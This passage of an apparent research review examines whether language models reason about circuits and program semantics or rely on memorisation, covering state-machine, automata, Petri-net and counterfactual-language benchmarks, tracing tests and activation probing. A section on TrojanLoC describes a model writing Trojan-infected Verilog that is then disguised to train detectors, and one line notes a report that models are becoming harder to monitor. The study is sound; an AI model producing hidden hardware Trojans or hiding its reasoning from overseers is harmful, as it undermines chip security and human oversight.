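| Qwen3-14B | 55.2 → 85.1% | 23.9 → 67.2% | 4.5 → 34.3% |

Qwen3-14B solved 23 hard problems, up from 3, which is far too large a gain to be chance. The 8-billion-parameter model gained only two and the 4-billion-parameter model only three, so there is good evidence of transfer for just one of the three models.

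Before training, Qwen3-14B's implied accuracy per transition was 95.1%, 95.6% and 95.4% on the three levels. After training, it was 98.7%, 98.8% and 98.4%. Training seems to have made the model more reliable at each transition, and the improvement carried over to machines about twice as large. Over 65 transitions, a gain of three points per transition is enough to raise the score from 4.5% to 34.3%.

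This supports the view that the model learned a procedure, since memorised small machines would be of little use on large random ones. But the same generator made the training and test problems, and GPT-5 wrote all the descriptions in much the same style, so Qwen3-14B may have learned to translate that particular style. Wu and colleagues report one sign of wider benefit. After the same training, Qwen3-4B could answer some state-machine questions from VerilogEval that it had failed before.

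#### Agreement with older tests

Across the 18 models, average scores on *LLM-FSM* correlate strongly with scores on VerilogEval (0.83) and RTLLM (0.84). This suggests that much of the skill measured by the two older benchmarks is real, because scores that came mostly from leaked answers would be poor predictors of how a model handles newly generated machines.

The correlation between scores on the old and new tests is weaker evidence than it looks. The models range from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, and larger and newer models do better on almost any test, so scores on almost any two tests would correlate to some extent. Models with similar scores on the old tests can still differ greatly on the new one. Llama 4 Scout solved 48.7% of VerilogEval and gpt-oss-20B solved 46.8%, but when they wrote Verilog for the random machines, Llama 4 Scout solved 9.7% and gpt-oss-20B solved 36.5%. One likely reason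 is that gpt-oss-20B reasons in writing before it answers and Llama 4 Scout doesn't.

### A sharp drop on new automata

The clearest published drop in performance between familiar and new problems comes from outside hardware. *Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could construct finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string of letters, changes state after each one, and accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. It is in effect a state machine with a single yes-or-no output.

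The familiar set has 90 problems from textbooks and university courses, such as accepting every string that ends in "ab". The new set has 180 problems that the team couldn't find online.

| Model | Familiar problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning version) | 89.5% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% |

The team wrote 60 of the new problems by hand, by combining conditions that rarely occur together. For the other 120, it drew a random automaton and worked backwards to a formula for the strings that the automaton accepts. This relies on Arden's theorem: if a set of strings R satisfies

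R = Q + RP,

and P doesn't include the empty string, then R = QP\*. Here + means "or", and the star means "repeated any number of times". Suppose the automaton can be in its start state only at the beginning or after reading b in that same state. Then Q is the empty string, P is b, and the strings that lead to the start state are b\*, meaning any number of b's. Doing this for every state gives a formula that is probably unlike any in a textbook, along with an automaton known to be correct.

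Shelat and colleagues conclude that the models mostly succeed by memorisation. But the new problems are also harder, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. Their leading example compares two conditions on strings of a's and b's. The familiar condition requires the third letter from the end to be an a, while the new one requires the fourth letter from the end to be an a and also forbids any a after "bb". The team calls the two closely related, and all three models solved the first and failed the second. However, the smallest automaton for the first condition has 8 states, and the smallest for the second has 17. Gemini's answer to the second had 16 states, so it couldn't have been right.

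The new set as a whole also leans toward harder problems. The team rated 41% of the new problems as hard, and the generated ones among them typically need at least 13 states. Many of the familiar problems are simple conditions in plain English, while the generated ones are deeply nested formulas.

The models also had little room to write out their reasoning. The prompts called for only the finished automaton, and each answer was limited to 4,000 tokens. Even the prompt for step-by-step reasoning excluded the steps from the output, and it lowered every model's score. Grok, the only one of the three models that the team ran in a version designated for reasoning, did by far the best on the new problems. Prompts that named specific construction methods raised Gemini's score from 29.3% to 54.0%, but this may be only because four such methods gave it more attempts.

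The drop therefore shows that these models couldn't reliably produce large, unfamiliar automata when they had to answer almost at once. To show memorisation, the experiment would need to compare familiar and new problems of equal difficulty, such as automata with the same number of states and descriptions of the same length.

### Newer models with more time

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on randomly generated Petri nets and varied how long the models could reason. A Petri net is a diagram in which places hold tokens and each transition takes tokens from some places and adds them to others. The arrangement of tokens is the net's state. Some problems require the model to count the different states a net can reach within a given number of steps, and others to decide whether the net can ever get stuck. The labels are shuffled so that models can't use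 names as clues.

| Model and reasoning effort | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 82.7% | 52.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest effort | 96.4% | 90.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, medium effort | 84.3% | 70.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, highest effort | 92.7% | 83.8% | 71.7% |

Random guessing would score about 25%. On the hard problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored barely above that at medium effort but solved more than three quarters at the highest effort. Someone who tested it only at medium effort might have concluded that it couldn't reason about large unfamiliar systems. The improvement makes it more likely that having too little room to reason caused much of the drop on new automata.

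These questions also demand more than *LLM-FSM* does, because the description doesn't contain the answer and the model has to work it out from the rules. Hardware engineers use Petri nets to model systems in which several things happen at once. Petri nets aren't circuits, but following one resembles following a set of registers from tick to tick. The results are good evidence that the best models of 2026 can reason about new structures, though they don't show that the models do so when the structure is written in Verilog.

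The newest hardware scores come from models that could use tools. *BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) turned published software for tasks such as cryptography, compression and signal processing into 60 hardware problems. The algorithms are public, but matching Verilog designs may not be, so the models may not have seen one. The models could write, test and revise their designs over up to 60 turns.

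| Model | VerilogEval | RTLLM | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96.8% | 98.0% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.4% | 98.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.3% | 84.0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.9% | 88.0% | 36.7% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is within seven points of GPT-5.6 Terra on VerilogEval but 48 points behind on the new problems. A high score on VerilogEval doesn't guarantee a high score on new problems, at least for a small model. The new designs are also the longest of the three sets, so length could account for some of the gap.

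Wu and colleagues then had another model, Qwen3.8-27B, search for software that would exercise its weak points and turn that software into practice problems. Reinforcement learning that started with 60 problems and added 100 of these practice problems raised the model's score on the 60 test problems from 55.0% to 75.0%. Training on a fixed set of 540 problems raised it to 73.3%, which is one fewer test problem solved.

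## Do models follow the rules of a circuit language when the rules are changed?

However new those circuits were, they obeyed the ordinary rules of their language. A counterfactual task, as described earlier, changes a rule to see whether a model applies it or merely remembers what usually follows. Suppose a prompt shows the half adder from earlier and states that `&` means OR in this dialect:

```verilog
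assign sum  = a ^ b;
assign cout = a & b;
```

Under the changed rules, `cout` is 1 when a is 1 and b is 0. In ordinary Verilog it is 0, as it is in almost every half adder in the training data. The rule change leaves all the usual cues in place but makes them point to the wrong answer, whereas renaming signals only removes a cue.

A language can be unfamiliar in its symbols, in its meanings, or in both:

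| | Usual meaning | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual symbols | `a & b` is AND | `a & b` is OR |
| New symbols | `a ★ b` is AND | `a ★ b` is an operation that no common language has |

A model has to look up the meaning of both ★ and a redefined `&`, but with `&` it also has to ignore the meaning the symbol has almost everywhere else.

### Redefined operators and gates

*When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tests Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on 30 short questions about logic and circuits. The models had one attempt at each question and no tools. Some questions redefine an operator or a gate. Others omit necessary information or contain a contradiction, and a model earns credit on these only by pointing out the problem. Claude and ChatGPT scored 90%, and Gemini scored 80%.

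In Boolean algebra, AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". One question redefines AB as A + B and tells the model to simplify AB + A′B. With the usual meaning, the answer is

AB + A′B = (A + A′)B = B.

With the new definition, it is

(A + B) + (A′ + B) = A + A′ + B = 1.

ChatGPT and Gemini both answered B, while Claude applied the new definition.

Thota and colleagues describe such errors as persistent and as the most common kind, but the numbers are too small to support that. Only seven questions tested redefinitions. Claude and ChatGPT each got six right and Gemini got five, so the models usually followed the new definitions. For a score of six out of seven, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to almost 100%. The study's list of failures includes just three answers that revert to a usual meaning, and at least six in which a model assumed something the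 question hadn't specified, such as whether a reset acts at 1 or at 0. The list also marks eight of Gemini's answers wrong, although a score of 80% implies six.

The wording may also have caused part of the problem. The list gives the redefinition as "AB = A + B", which a reader could read as an equation about ordinary AND and OR. In that case the usual meanings still apply, and B is correct. Elsewhere the study words it as "AB is defined as A+B", which is much clearer.

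Claude made its one error of this kind on a question that defined a NAND gate as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate behaves. Claude rejected the definition and used the standard NAND table, while ChatGPT accepted it. An engineer who found that definition in a datasheet would probably suspect a misprint and ask. Elsewhere in the study, models get credit for the same caution when they reject a question's instruction to assume that A + A′ = 0. A fair test of whether models follow changed rules has to make clear that the change is deliberate.

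### Swapped operators and new symbols

Thimmaiah and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the models a complete set of rules. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses C\*, a small C-like language with assignments, branches and loops. Each prompt contains the grammar, a formal rule for every operation, and a program. The model must predict the final value of every variable.

The team changed the rules in two ways. In the swapped version, + means subtraction and − means addition. Multiplication and division also swap meanings, as do "less than" and "greater than", "equal" and "not equal", and "and" and "or". In the other version, letters from an ancient alphabet replace the operators and keywords, with the same meanings.

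A short C\* program shows how a swap can reveal which rules a model follows:

```c
int x; int y;
x = 6;
y = 2;
if ((x > y)) { x = (x - y); } else { x = (x * y); };
```

| Swapped rules that the model applies | Final value of x |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Arithmetic only | 8 |
| Comparison only | 12 |
| Both | 3 |

With both swaps, `x > y` means "6 is less than 2", which is false. The program therefore takes the `else` branch, where `*` divides 6 by 2.

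The team also wrote the rules in two notations. The coarse one has a single rule for a whole operation, and the fine one splits the operation into small steps. These are the percentages of 162 short programs, typically 19 lines long, that six of the models got right:

| Model | Ordinary, coarse | Swapped, coarse | New symbols, coarse | Ordinary, fine | Swapped, fine | New symbols, fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
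| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| GPT-4o mini, reasoning in steps | 78 | 2 | 38 | 65 | 3 | 27 |

Under the fine rules, DeepSeek-Qwen got 77% right with new symbols and 3% with swapped ones. It could evidently look up an unknown symbol and apply its rule many times in a row, but when the symbol was a plus sign, it seems to have used the meaning it already knew. It is unlikely to have misunderstood the notation, because most models could almost always match a rule to its English description in a multiple-choice test. A more direct check of whether it used the familiar meanings would be to count the wrong answers that match what the ordinary rules would give, like the 4 above.

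QwQ scored 71% on swapped operators with the coarse rules and 7% with the fine ones, although both sets describe the same language. A fixed inability to override an operator's familiar meaning therefore doesn't explain its failure with the fine rules.

Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that language models often rely on learned associations instead of the rules they are given. That fits most of the 11 models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well on short programs when the rules were changed, so this reliance isn't inherent to language models.

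Gemini did much worse on long programs. On randomly generated programs of about 800 lines, it scored 69% with the coarse rules under ordinary meanings, 49% with new symbols and 26% with swapped operators. The number of steps the programs ran can't fully explain the drop, because Gemini still scored 85% with swapped operators on another set of programs, which were about 106 lines long but ran for nearly as many steps (180 against 190). The randomly generated programs have far more text and deeper nesting.

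Even the score of 26% could result from Gemini occasionally slipping back to the old meaning while following the new rules at most steps. If each of 190 steps has the same chance of being right, a fall from 69% to 26% corresponds to a fall in accuracy per step from about 99.8% to 99.3%.

### An easier question with the opposite result

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, gave open models a simpler task in C\*. The models had to say whether a program runs or stops with an error, and which rule it breaks if it stops. The test includes five kinds of error: a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, division by zero, a remainder operation with a zero divisor, and use of an undeclared variable. Each kind makes up a sixth of the test, as do valid programs.

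This time new symbols lowered scores more than swapped operators did. On the short programs, the median drops were 32 and 19 points, respectively. Marinov and colleagues take both drops as evidence that models rely on patterns learned in training.

The choice of errors probably explains the reversal. Swapping operators does not change `break`, `continue`, the remainder sign or variable declarations. The only planted error it directly affects is division by zero, because `*` now means division. A model that ignored the swap but made no other mistakes would therefore score about five sixths, or 83%. The highest score with swapped operators was 81%, so none of these scores is good evidence that a model followed the new rules. New symbols replace `break` and `continue` as well as the operators, and a model has to consult the rules to recognise them.

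DeepSeek-Qwen 32B fits this account well. With the coarse rules, it scored 99% under ordinary meanings, 98% with new symbols and 77% with swapped operators. The 22-point drop with swapped operators is roughly the share of the test that the swap affects.

### What carries over to hardware

The findings about operators should apply fairly directly to Verilog, since a model evaluates `a & b` there much as it evaluates an expression in C\*. The findings about running a program apply less well, because C\* executes its statements one after another. Neither benchmark changes any rules similar to those for a clock tick.

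Exchanging the meanings of `<=` and `=` would test whether a model follows those rules. In the new dialect, both registers of the swap circuit from the beginning would hold 1 after the first tick, but a model that still applies the usual meanings would predict that they swap. The exchange changes only the order of events and adds no new symbols or kinds of arithmetic.

A model that writes out its reasoning can do what a simulator does, which is to work out every new register value from the old ones before storing any. Li, Mandell and Pan (2026), in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, see a fundamental mismatch between models that write one token at a time and hardware in which everything happens at once. But the same argument would apply to engineers, who also write one line at a time. If a model treats the order of the lines as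 the order of events, it has made a mistake about the rules that the way it produces text did not force on it.

### Rare hardware languages

Tests in languages with little training data mostly pair new symbols with familiar meanings. One such language is Chisel, a hardware language built on the programming language Scala. In *ReChisel*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found about 80,000 lines of Chisel on GitHub, compared with 1.6 million lines of Verilog and SystemVerilog. Wang and colleagues counted a few hundred repositories for Chisel and two newer languages, Veryl and Spade, compared with tens of thousands for Verilog and VHDL.

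Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Silicon*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 the same 202 tasks from VerilogEval and RTLLM in six languages. A compiler turned each design into Verilog, and the usual testbench then checked it. Adding up the results for the three models gives:

| Language | Compiled | Passed, of those that compiled | Passed, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
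| Verilog | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| VHDL | 82% | 76% | 62% |
| Chisel | 68% | 78% | 53% |
| Bluespec | 74% | 72% | 53% |
| PyMTL3 (based on Python) | 61% | 71% | 43% |
| C, converted to hardware | 99% | 6% | 5% |

The result for C is weak evidence about the models. The conversion tool produces circuits with start and finish signals that the testbenches aren't written to handle, so even a correct design can fail.

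In Chisel, twice as many designs failed to compile as failed in simulation. Once a Chisel design compiled, it worked almost as often as a Verilog one, which suggests that the models struggled mainly with syntax. But the designs that compiled were probably the easier ones, and the model with the higher pass rate among compiled designs solved fewer tasks overall. Claude got 123 Chisel designs to compile and 85% of them passed, while GPT-5.4 got 164 to compile and 70% passed.

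The pass rates also include up to two rounds of repair, which the models did on the converted Verilog rather than in the original language. Repair fixed 33% of the failing Verilog designs, 41% of the PyMTL3 ones and 10–22% of the Chisel ones. These figures imply that, of the designs that compiled, about 78% passed before any repair in Verilog, 72–75% in Chisel and 50% in PyMTL3. Syntax therefore still looks like the problem in Chisel, but not in PyMTL3.

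Bluespec comes closest to a change of meaning. A designer using Bluespec writes rules that each act as a single indivisible step, and the compiler decides when they run. The models did about as well in it as in Chisel, but a small circuit may need only one or two rules, and with so few the scheduling hardly matters. The gap between the best and worst of the six languages was wider for circuits with memory than for combinational ones. Fu and colleagues point out that the languages' meanings differ most for memory, but memory also requires extra syntax for clocks and resets.

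#### Habits from a neighbouring language

Older models did far worse in Chisel. Niu and colleagues report these pass@1 scores:

| Model | Chisel | Verilog |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 59% |

Many of the errors look like habits carried over from better-known languages. The models sometimes wrote `asInstanceOf[SInt]`, an ordinary Scala conversion, to treat a signal as a signed number, where Chisel requires `asSInt`. In another case, a `switch` block left a signal without a value for some inputs. The standard fix in Verilog is a default branch, but Chisel's `switch` doesn't allow one. The model kept adding default statements inside the block even though the compiler had reported the error. The swapped plus sign creates the same problem artificially, since the code looks familiar but the usual approach is wrong.

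A short description of the language can help a great deal. Zakharov, Rabiei Kashanaki and Renau (2025), in *Enabling New HDLs with Agents*, gave older models a summary of an unfamiliar language, a few examples and the compiler's error messages. GPT-3.5's success rate rose from 3% to 48% in DSLX, a language from Google's XLS project, and Mixtral 8x7B's rose from zero to 35% in PyRTL. These models could evidently apply some of their knowledge of circuits in a syntax they could hardly write before. But part of the gain came from the compiler feedback and other support, because the same method also raised a larger Mixtral model from 13% to 53% in Verilog.

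Most of these tests reuse familiar problems, so a model might recall a Verilog solution and translate it. In *PyHDL-Eval*, Batten, Pinckney and colleagues (2024) wrote 168 new problems for five Python-based languages, including PyMTL3 and Amaranth. Testing current models on new problems like these would show more about how they handle a rare language, provided the solutions haven't since leaked into their training data.

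### Newly invented languages

*CktFormalizer* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced CktLean, a hardware language inside the proof assistant Lean. On four benchmarks, between 91.1% and 99.4% of the designs that models wrote in it compiled. A type checker reported errors as the models worked, so this shows that they can learn to write a new syntax with help, but not that they understood what the circuits did.

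Li and colleagues tested newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, with a language the researchers created based on the verification language Dafny. The model first writes a formal contract for the circuit, then fills in one design decision at a time. A prover checks each decision before the system accepts it. For a circuit that finds the greatest common divisor of two registers, the model split the work into three cases (a larger, b larger, both equal) and proposed subtracting the smaller number from the larger. It also had to suggest a quantity that shrinks at every step, and it chose a + b.

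Of 210 problems without known flaws, this method solved 202 with Flash and 201 with Argon. The same models solved 198 and 200 when writing plain Verilog in one attempt. Li and colleagues argue that their system can't just reproduce a remembered design, because building one by proved steps is a new task for the models. That rules out copying the Verilog file, but the models could still have remembered the algorithms, since the circuits came from public benchmarks and subtracting the smaller number from the larger is Euclid's textbook method. The models could also retry steps that the prover rejected. The new language keeps the usual rule for registers, so the models had to learn a new way to write circuits, but the circuits' behavior was familiar.

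## Do models keep track of a circuit's state while they answer?

Most of the tests so far score a finished answer, such as a design or the location of a fault. To see whether a model works through a circuit's behaviour, a tester can also ask for the intermediate states, study its written reasoning, or look inside the network.

### Predicting behaviour tick by tick

The scrambled counter described earlier starts at 0, then goes to 5, 2, 7, 1 and 6. A random guess has a 1 in 32,768 chance of matching all five values. A model's full list of answers also helps to identify the method it used, such as adding 5 at every tick.

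The closest published tests differ from this task in some important way. In *VerilogReader*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 models Verilog code and asked for inputs that would execute particular lines. A simulator ran the inputs, the team's software marked the lines not yet reached, and the model tried again. To reach the code for one state of a state machine, the model has to find a series of inputs that leads there from reset, so it has to follow the transitions.

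GPT-4-Turbo reached nearly every line of a 16-state machine within 20 rounds. On machines with more than 64 states, it never reached more than half of the lines. The largest had 128 states and over 500 lines of code. These results are only indirect evidence about tracing, because the feedback lets a model find some states by trial and error. Ma and colleagues compared the models with random inputs only on smaller designs, where the models needed far fewer inputs. GPT-4-Turbo is also several generations old, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has since written correct code for most random machines of 27 to 59 states.

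Liu, Cummings and Vadlamudi (2026), in *WaveformQA*, tested newer models on waveforms, which are a simulator's records of signal values over time. They took waveforms from five open-source processors and wrote a program that generated 360 questions about them, such as what value a signal has eight clock cycles after an interrupt. The model has to read the circuit's behaviour from the waveform but doesn't have to predict it. Of the questions that fitted into their context windows, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 81% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%.

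Gemini got 68% of the questions wrong when the waveform was in VCD, the standard format, and 21% wrong when it was in the team's alternative. VCD lists changes in order of time and shortens each signal's name to a character such as `!`, while the alternative groups the changes by signal and keeps the full names. A model can therefore fail because it can't find a value in the file, even if it could reason about the value once it found it. This may also explain why adding VCD waveforms to debugging problems helped only 8 of 21 models in *ChipBench*, a result that Liu and colleagues cite.

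Even in the better format, the models gave wrong answers to about 65% of the questions that asked for a value some cycles after an event. They did worst at listing signals in the order they next change, getting about 95% wrong. These rates are rough, because the four models combined gave only 30 answers to each type of question. The ordering questions may also be flawed, because many signals in a clocked design change at the same instant and so have no order.

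Engineers often draw waveforms as timing diagrams. *TD-Interpreter* (2025) describes an image model whose score on questions about these diagrams rose from 14 to 96 out of 100 after fine-tuning. The score measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so a wrong answer can score well. For example, "The output rises two ticks after the input" and "The output rises three ticks after the input" differ by only one word.

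### Tracing a machine from its transitions

In another benchmark, models do have to give every state. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) uses Mealy machines, state machines whose outputs depend on both the current state and inputs. A program built the machines from formal specifications. Each model received a list of transitions and a series of inputs, and had to give the output and next state at every step. The test has 1,500 problems.

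| Model | Steps right | Whole traces right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (reasons at length) | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning at length | 77.8% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, standard mode | 78.6% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 33.2% |

The team then hid part of the transition list. When DeepSeek V3.2 could see only a quarter of the transitions, the share of traces it got entirely right fell from 45% to 1% in standard mode and from 64% to 4% with long reasoning. The model had evidently been using the list, since its accuracy would have fallen much less if it had been guessing from how such machines usually behave. This is good evidence that the model follows a general procedure, but it doesn't show that the model could first extract the transitions from Verilog.

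Holzer and colleagues also asked models to work backward from an output to the inputs that were necessary for it, which is closer to debugging. In their example, a program puts a code change on hold whenever the reviewer hasn't approved it, whether or not its tests pass. If the tests passed but the reviewer didn't approve, only the missing approval was necessary for the hold. On steps where at least one input was necessary, DeepSeek R1 got 32% right.

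When models in standard mode answered wrongly, they nearly always named too many inputs. In 74% of cases, V3.2 gave the full condition attached to the transition, which in this example would be "tests passed and not approved". Hiding three quarters of the transitions lowered its accuracy on this question only from 24% to 21%, so it was hardly using the rest of the machine.

Tracing an unfamiliar machine correctly is circuit reasoning in the sense used here, although the benchmark's subtitle describes this forward task as "just simulation". The same model followed the transitions for one question and used a shortcut for another, so a good score at tracing doesn't guarantee that a model will find the cause of a failure.

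### When does written reasoning count as evidence?

For DeepSeek V3.2, long reasoning raised the share of perfect traces from 41% to 77%, while the share of correct steps barely changed. With long reasoning, nearly every answer was either perfect or scored zero. Any answer that the software couldn't parse scored zero, so many of the zeros may reflect unusable answers rather than bad tracing. Wu and colleagues likewise found that models were more reliable on the random state machines of *LLM-FSM* when given more computation while answering.

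Writing helps because the text serves as memory. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2026) describes an extreme example, a prompt for simulating a Turing machine, which is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The prompt divides each move into seven written steps. In one, the model copies the current state from the text, so it never has to remember it. In another, it looks up the rule for that state and symbol, and later steps prepare the replacement text.

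A written trace of the scrambled counter works the same way. Once the model has written "after tick 2: 2", it only has to find the line of the table that begins with 2. However, the Turing machine prompt supplies the whole procedure, so success with it would show that a model can carry out the procedure, though the model might not choose it by itself.

*TempoBench* can't show whether models can track a circuit's state without writing it down, because even the standard-mode answers had to list the state at every step. Testing that would require asking for only the final state.

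A plausible trace also doesn't prove that the model used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had added two numbers by another method, and a model could also get a circuit's final value from its name and then write steps that lead there. A tester can check for this by changing the trace. Suppose a model has traced the scrambled counter as far as tick 2, and the tester replaces the value 2 with 7 before the model continues. If the model relies on the trace, it will write 1, 6 and 3, and its answer for tick 5 will change from 6 to 3. If it still answers 6, it either got the answer another way or noticed the error and corrected it. The tester can often tell which from the text the model writes next.

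A lack of written steps is also an unreliable sign that a model is guessing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If a model gave only final values but was right on hundreds of random tables, it would almost certainly be working out the states without writing them down. Finding out how requires looking at its internal activity.

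### Reading a state from a model's activations

A language model represents each token it processes with long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity from these numbers. To probe for a counter's value, they would record the activations in many runs, label each recording with the true value, train the probe on some of the recordings and test it on the rest.

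A probe can succeed even if the model hasn't worked out the value. The activations might contain only a record of the text, from which the probe learns to compute the value itself. Researchers often check for this with a control task, which gives the probe random labels. If the probe learns those just as well, its accuracy on the real labels is little evidence that the model worked out the value. But random labels have no connection to the meaning of the text, so this control can't detect a probe that has learned to compute the value from the recorded text.

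Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a control for that case. They used five commands from Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down. They trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 examples. Each example had five pairs of grids from before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself, which was 6 to 10 commands long. The examples never showed the grid between two commands. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

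While the model wrote each program, the researchers recorded its activations after every command. They trained probes to read the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Over the second half of the model's training, the probes became more accurate as the model got better at writing correct programs.

For the control, the researchers kept the programs and activations but changed what the commands meant. In one version, left and right turns swapped. In the other, every command had a new meaning, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example. They worked out where the robot would have been under the new meanings and trained new probes to read that instead. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. These are the average accuracies over the three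 quantities:

| Probe | Ordinary meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the ordinary meanings. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model itself represents the robot's state, and that next-token training can therefore teach a model what programs do.

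The comparison has two weaknesses. First, when all the meanings change, four of the five commands turn the robot, compared with two under the ordinary meanings. The robot's state then changes more often, which probably makes it harder to compute from a list of commands. Second, the activations may contain information from the "after" grids, which show where the robot ends up under the ordinary meanings and would help the probes for those meanings. Swapping left and right avoids the first problem, because the robot follows a mirror image of its usual path unless it meets an obstacle, but the gap is then only 1.7 to 5.9 points. The researchers expected a smaller gap here, since a probe can compute the mirrored position from the ordinary one. The results suggest that the model tracks the robot, but not conclusively.

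### Why an edit is stronger evidence than a probe

Even a perfect probe can't show that a model uses what the probe reads. The activations might contain the robot's position as a by-product that has no effect on the next command. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes probing, which finds correlations, from patching, which tests causes. In patching, researchers replace some activations and see whether the output changes accordingly.

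Jin and Rinard changed the meanings that their probes had to learn, but never edited the model's activations. They describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues (2023) did edit activations, in a model trained on transcripts of Othello games. Li's team used probes to find the model's representation of the board and then edited it. The model then generated moves that fitted the edited board. Anthropic ran the same kind of test when it replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Claude, as described earlier.

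### What do Trojan classifiers read?

The best-known use of a model's internal states on Verilog comes from hardware security. *TrojanLoC* starts with about 4,000 ordinary designs from public code and teaching material. GPT-4.1 wrote up to four infected versions of each, one for every type of Trojan in the study, and a script then removed comments about Trojans and replaced names that gave them away. The team ran the code through models with extra Verilog training, averaged the final activations over all tokens, and trained a conventional classifier on the averages.

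The best classifiers detected infected modules with an F1 of 0.99. About 80% of the modules were infected, so a classifier that always reported a Trojan would score 0.89. But the best classifiers also recognised clean modules with an F1 of 0.96, so they had found a real difference between the two groups.

That difference may lie in coding style rather than the circuits' behaviour. GPT-4.1 wrote the Trojans, while the clean code came from public sources, so a classifier could succeed by recognising GPT-4.1's style. The team doesn't report testing the classifier on clean designs to which GPT-4.1 had added harmless logic. If it flagged those additions too, it would be detecting who wrote the code.

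The results for single lines make this more likely. When the model processed each line without access to any other, the classifier still identified Trojan lines with an F1 of about 0.81. A line such as `cnt <= cnt + 1;` could belong to an ordinary counter or to a Trojan's trigger, and you can tell which only from the rest of the design. Including the neighbouring lines raised the score to about 0.88. Adding the activations for the whole module changed it by at most about a point, though a classifier that depended on behaviour should have gained much more.

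The classifier may also have done well partly by recognising clean lines it had already seen. The infected versions of a design share most of their lines with the original, so this could happen if versions of the same design were in both the training and test sets.

### The missing experiment

*VeriLoC* (2025) also uses a Verilog-tuned model, to predict which lines of code will lead to slow paths or crowded wiring on the chip. These properties of a line are fixed, as a Trojan label is, whereas a register's value can change at every clock tick. No published study seems to have read a register's value from a model's activations, or edited it there, while the model worked on Verilog.

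The scrambled counter would suit such a study. The model would have to give the value after five ticks without writing any steps. Researchers would first train a probe to read the value after two ticks, using thousands of random tables so that the probe couldn't memorise one. They could then train a second probe, as a control like Jin and Rinard's, to read the value reached by running each table backwards. The counter's table has every number once on each side, so following it from right to left takes the same number of look-ups. If the activations held only the text of the table, the two probes should do about equally well.

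Next, the researchers would replace the activations that represent 2, the counter's value after two ticks, with activations from another run that represent 7. They would then let the model finish. Three ticks after 7, the counter holds 3.

| Answer after the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 3 | The model continued tracing from the edited value |
| 7 | The edit only made the model more likely to output that number |
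| 6 | The model didn't use the edited activations, or had the original value stored elsewhere too |

If the model answered 3, and the result held across many tables and edits, that would be strong evidence that it tracks the circuit's state. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model might combine several ticks into one internal step and never represent the value after tick 2. The experiment also requires access to the model's activations, so outside researchers could run it on open models but not on closed ones such as Claude and GPT, which their developers would have to test.

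## How should an experiment with unfamiliar circuits be built?

Experiments that need only a model's answers also work on closed models. Many published experiments of this kind are hard to interpret because the unfamiliar circuits were also longer, harder or more vaguely described than the familiar ones. A better design changes one thing at a time and keeps the difficulty constant.

### What to change

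A circuit can be unfamiliar in at least five ways, all of which can start from a small counter written as a table of states:

| What changes | Familiar version | Unfamiliar version |
|---|---|---|
| Names | A counter called `up_counter` that counts up | The same counter called `m1` |
| Function | Eight states in a textbook order | Eight states in a random order |
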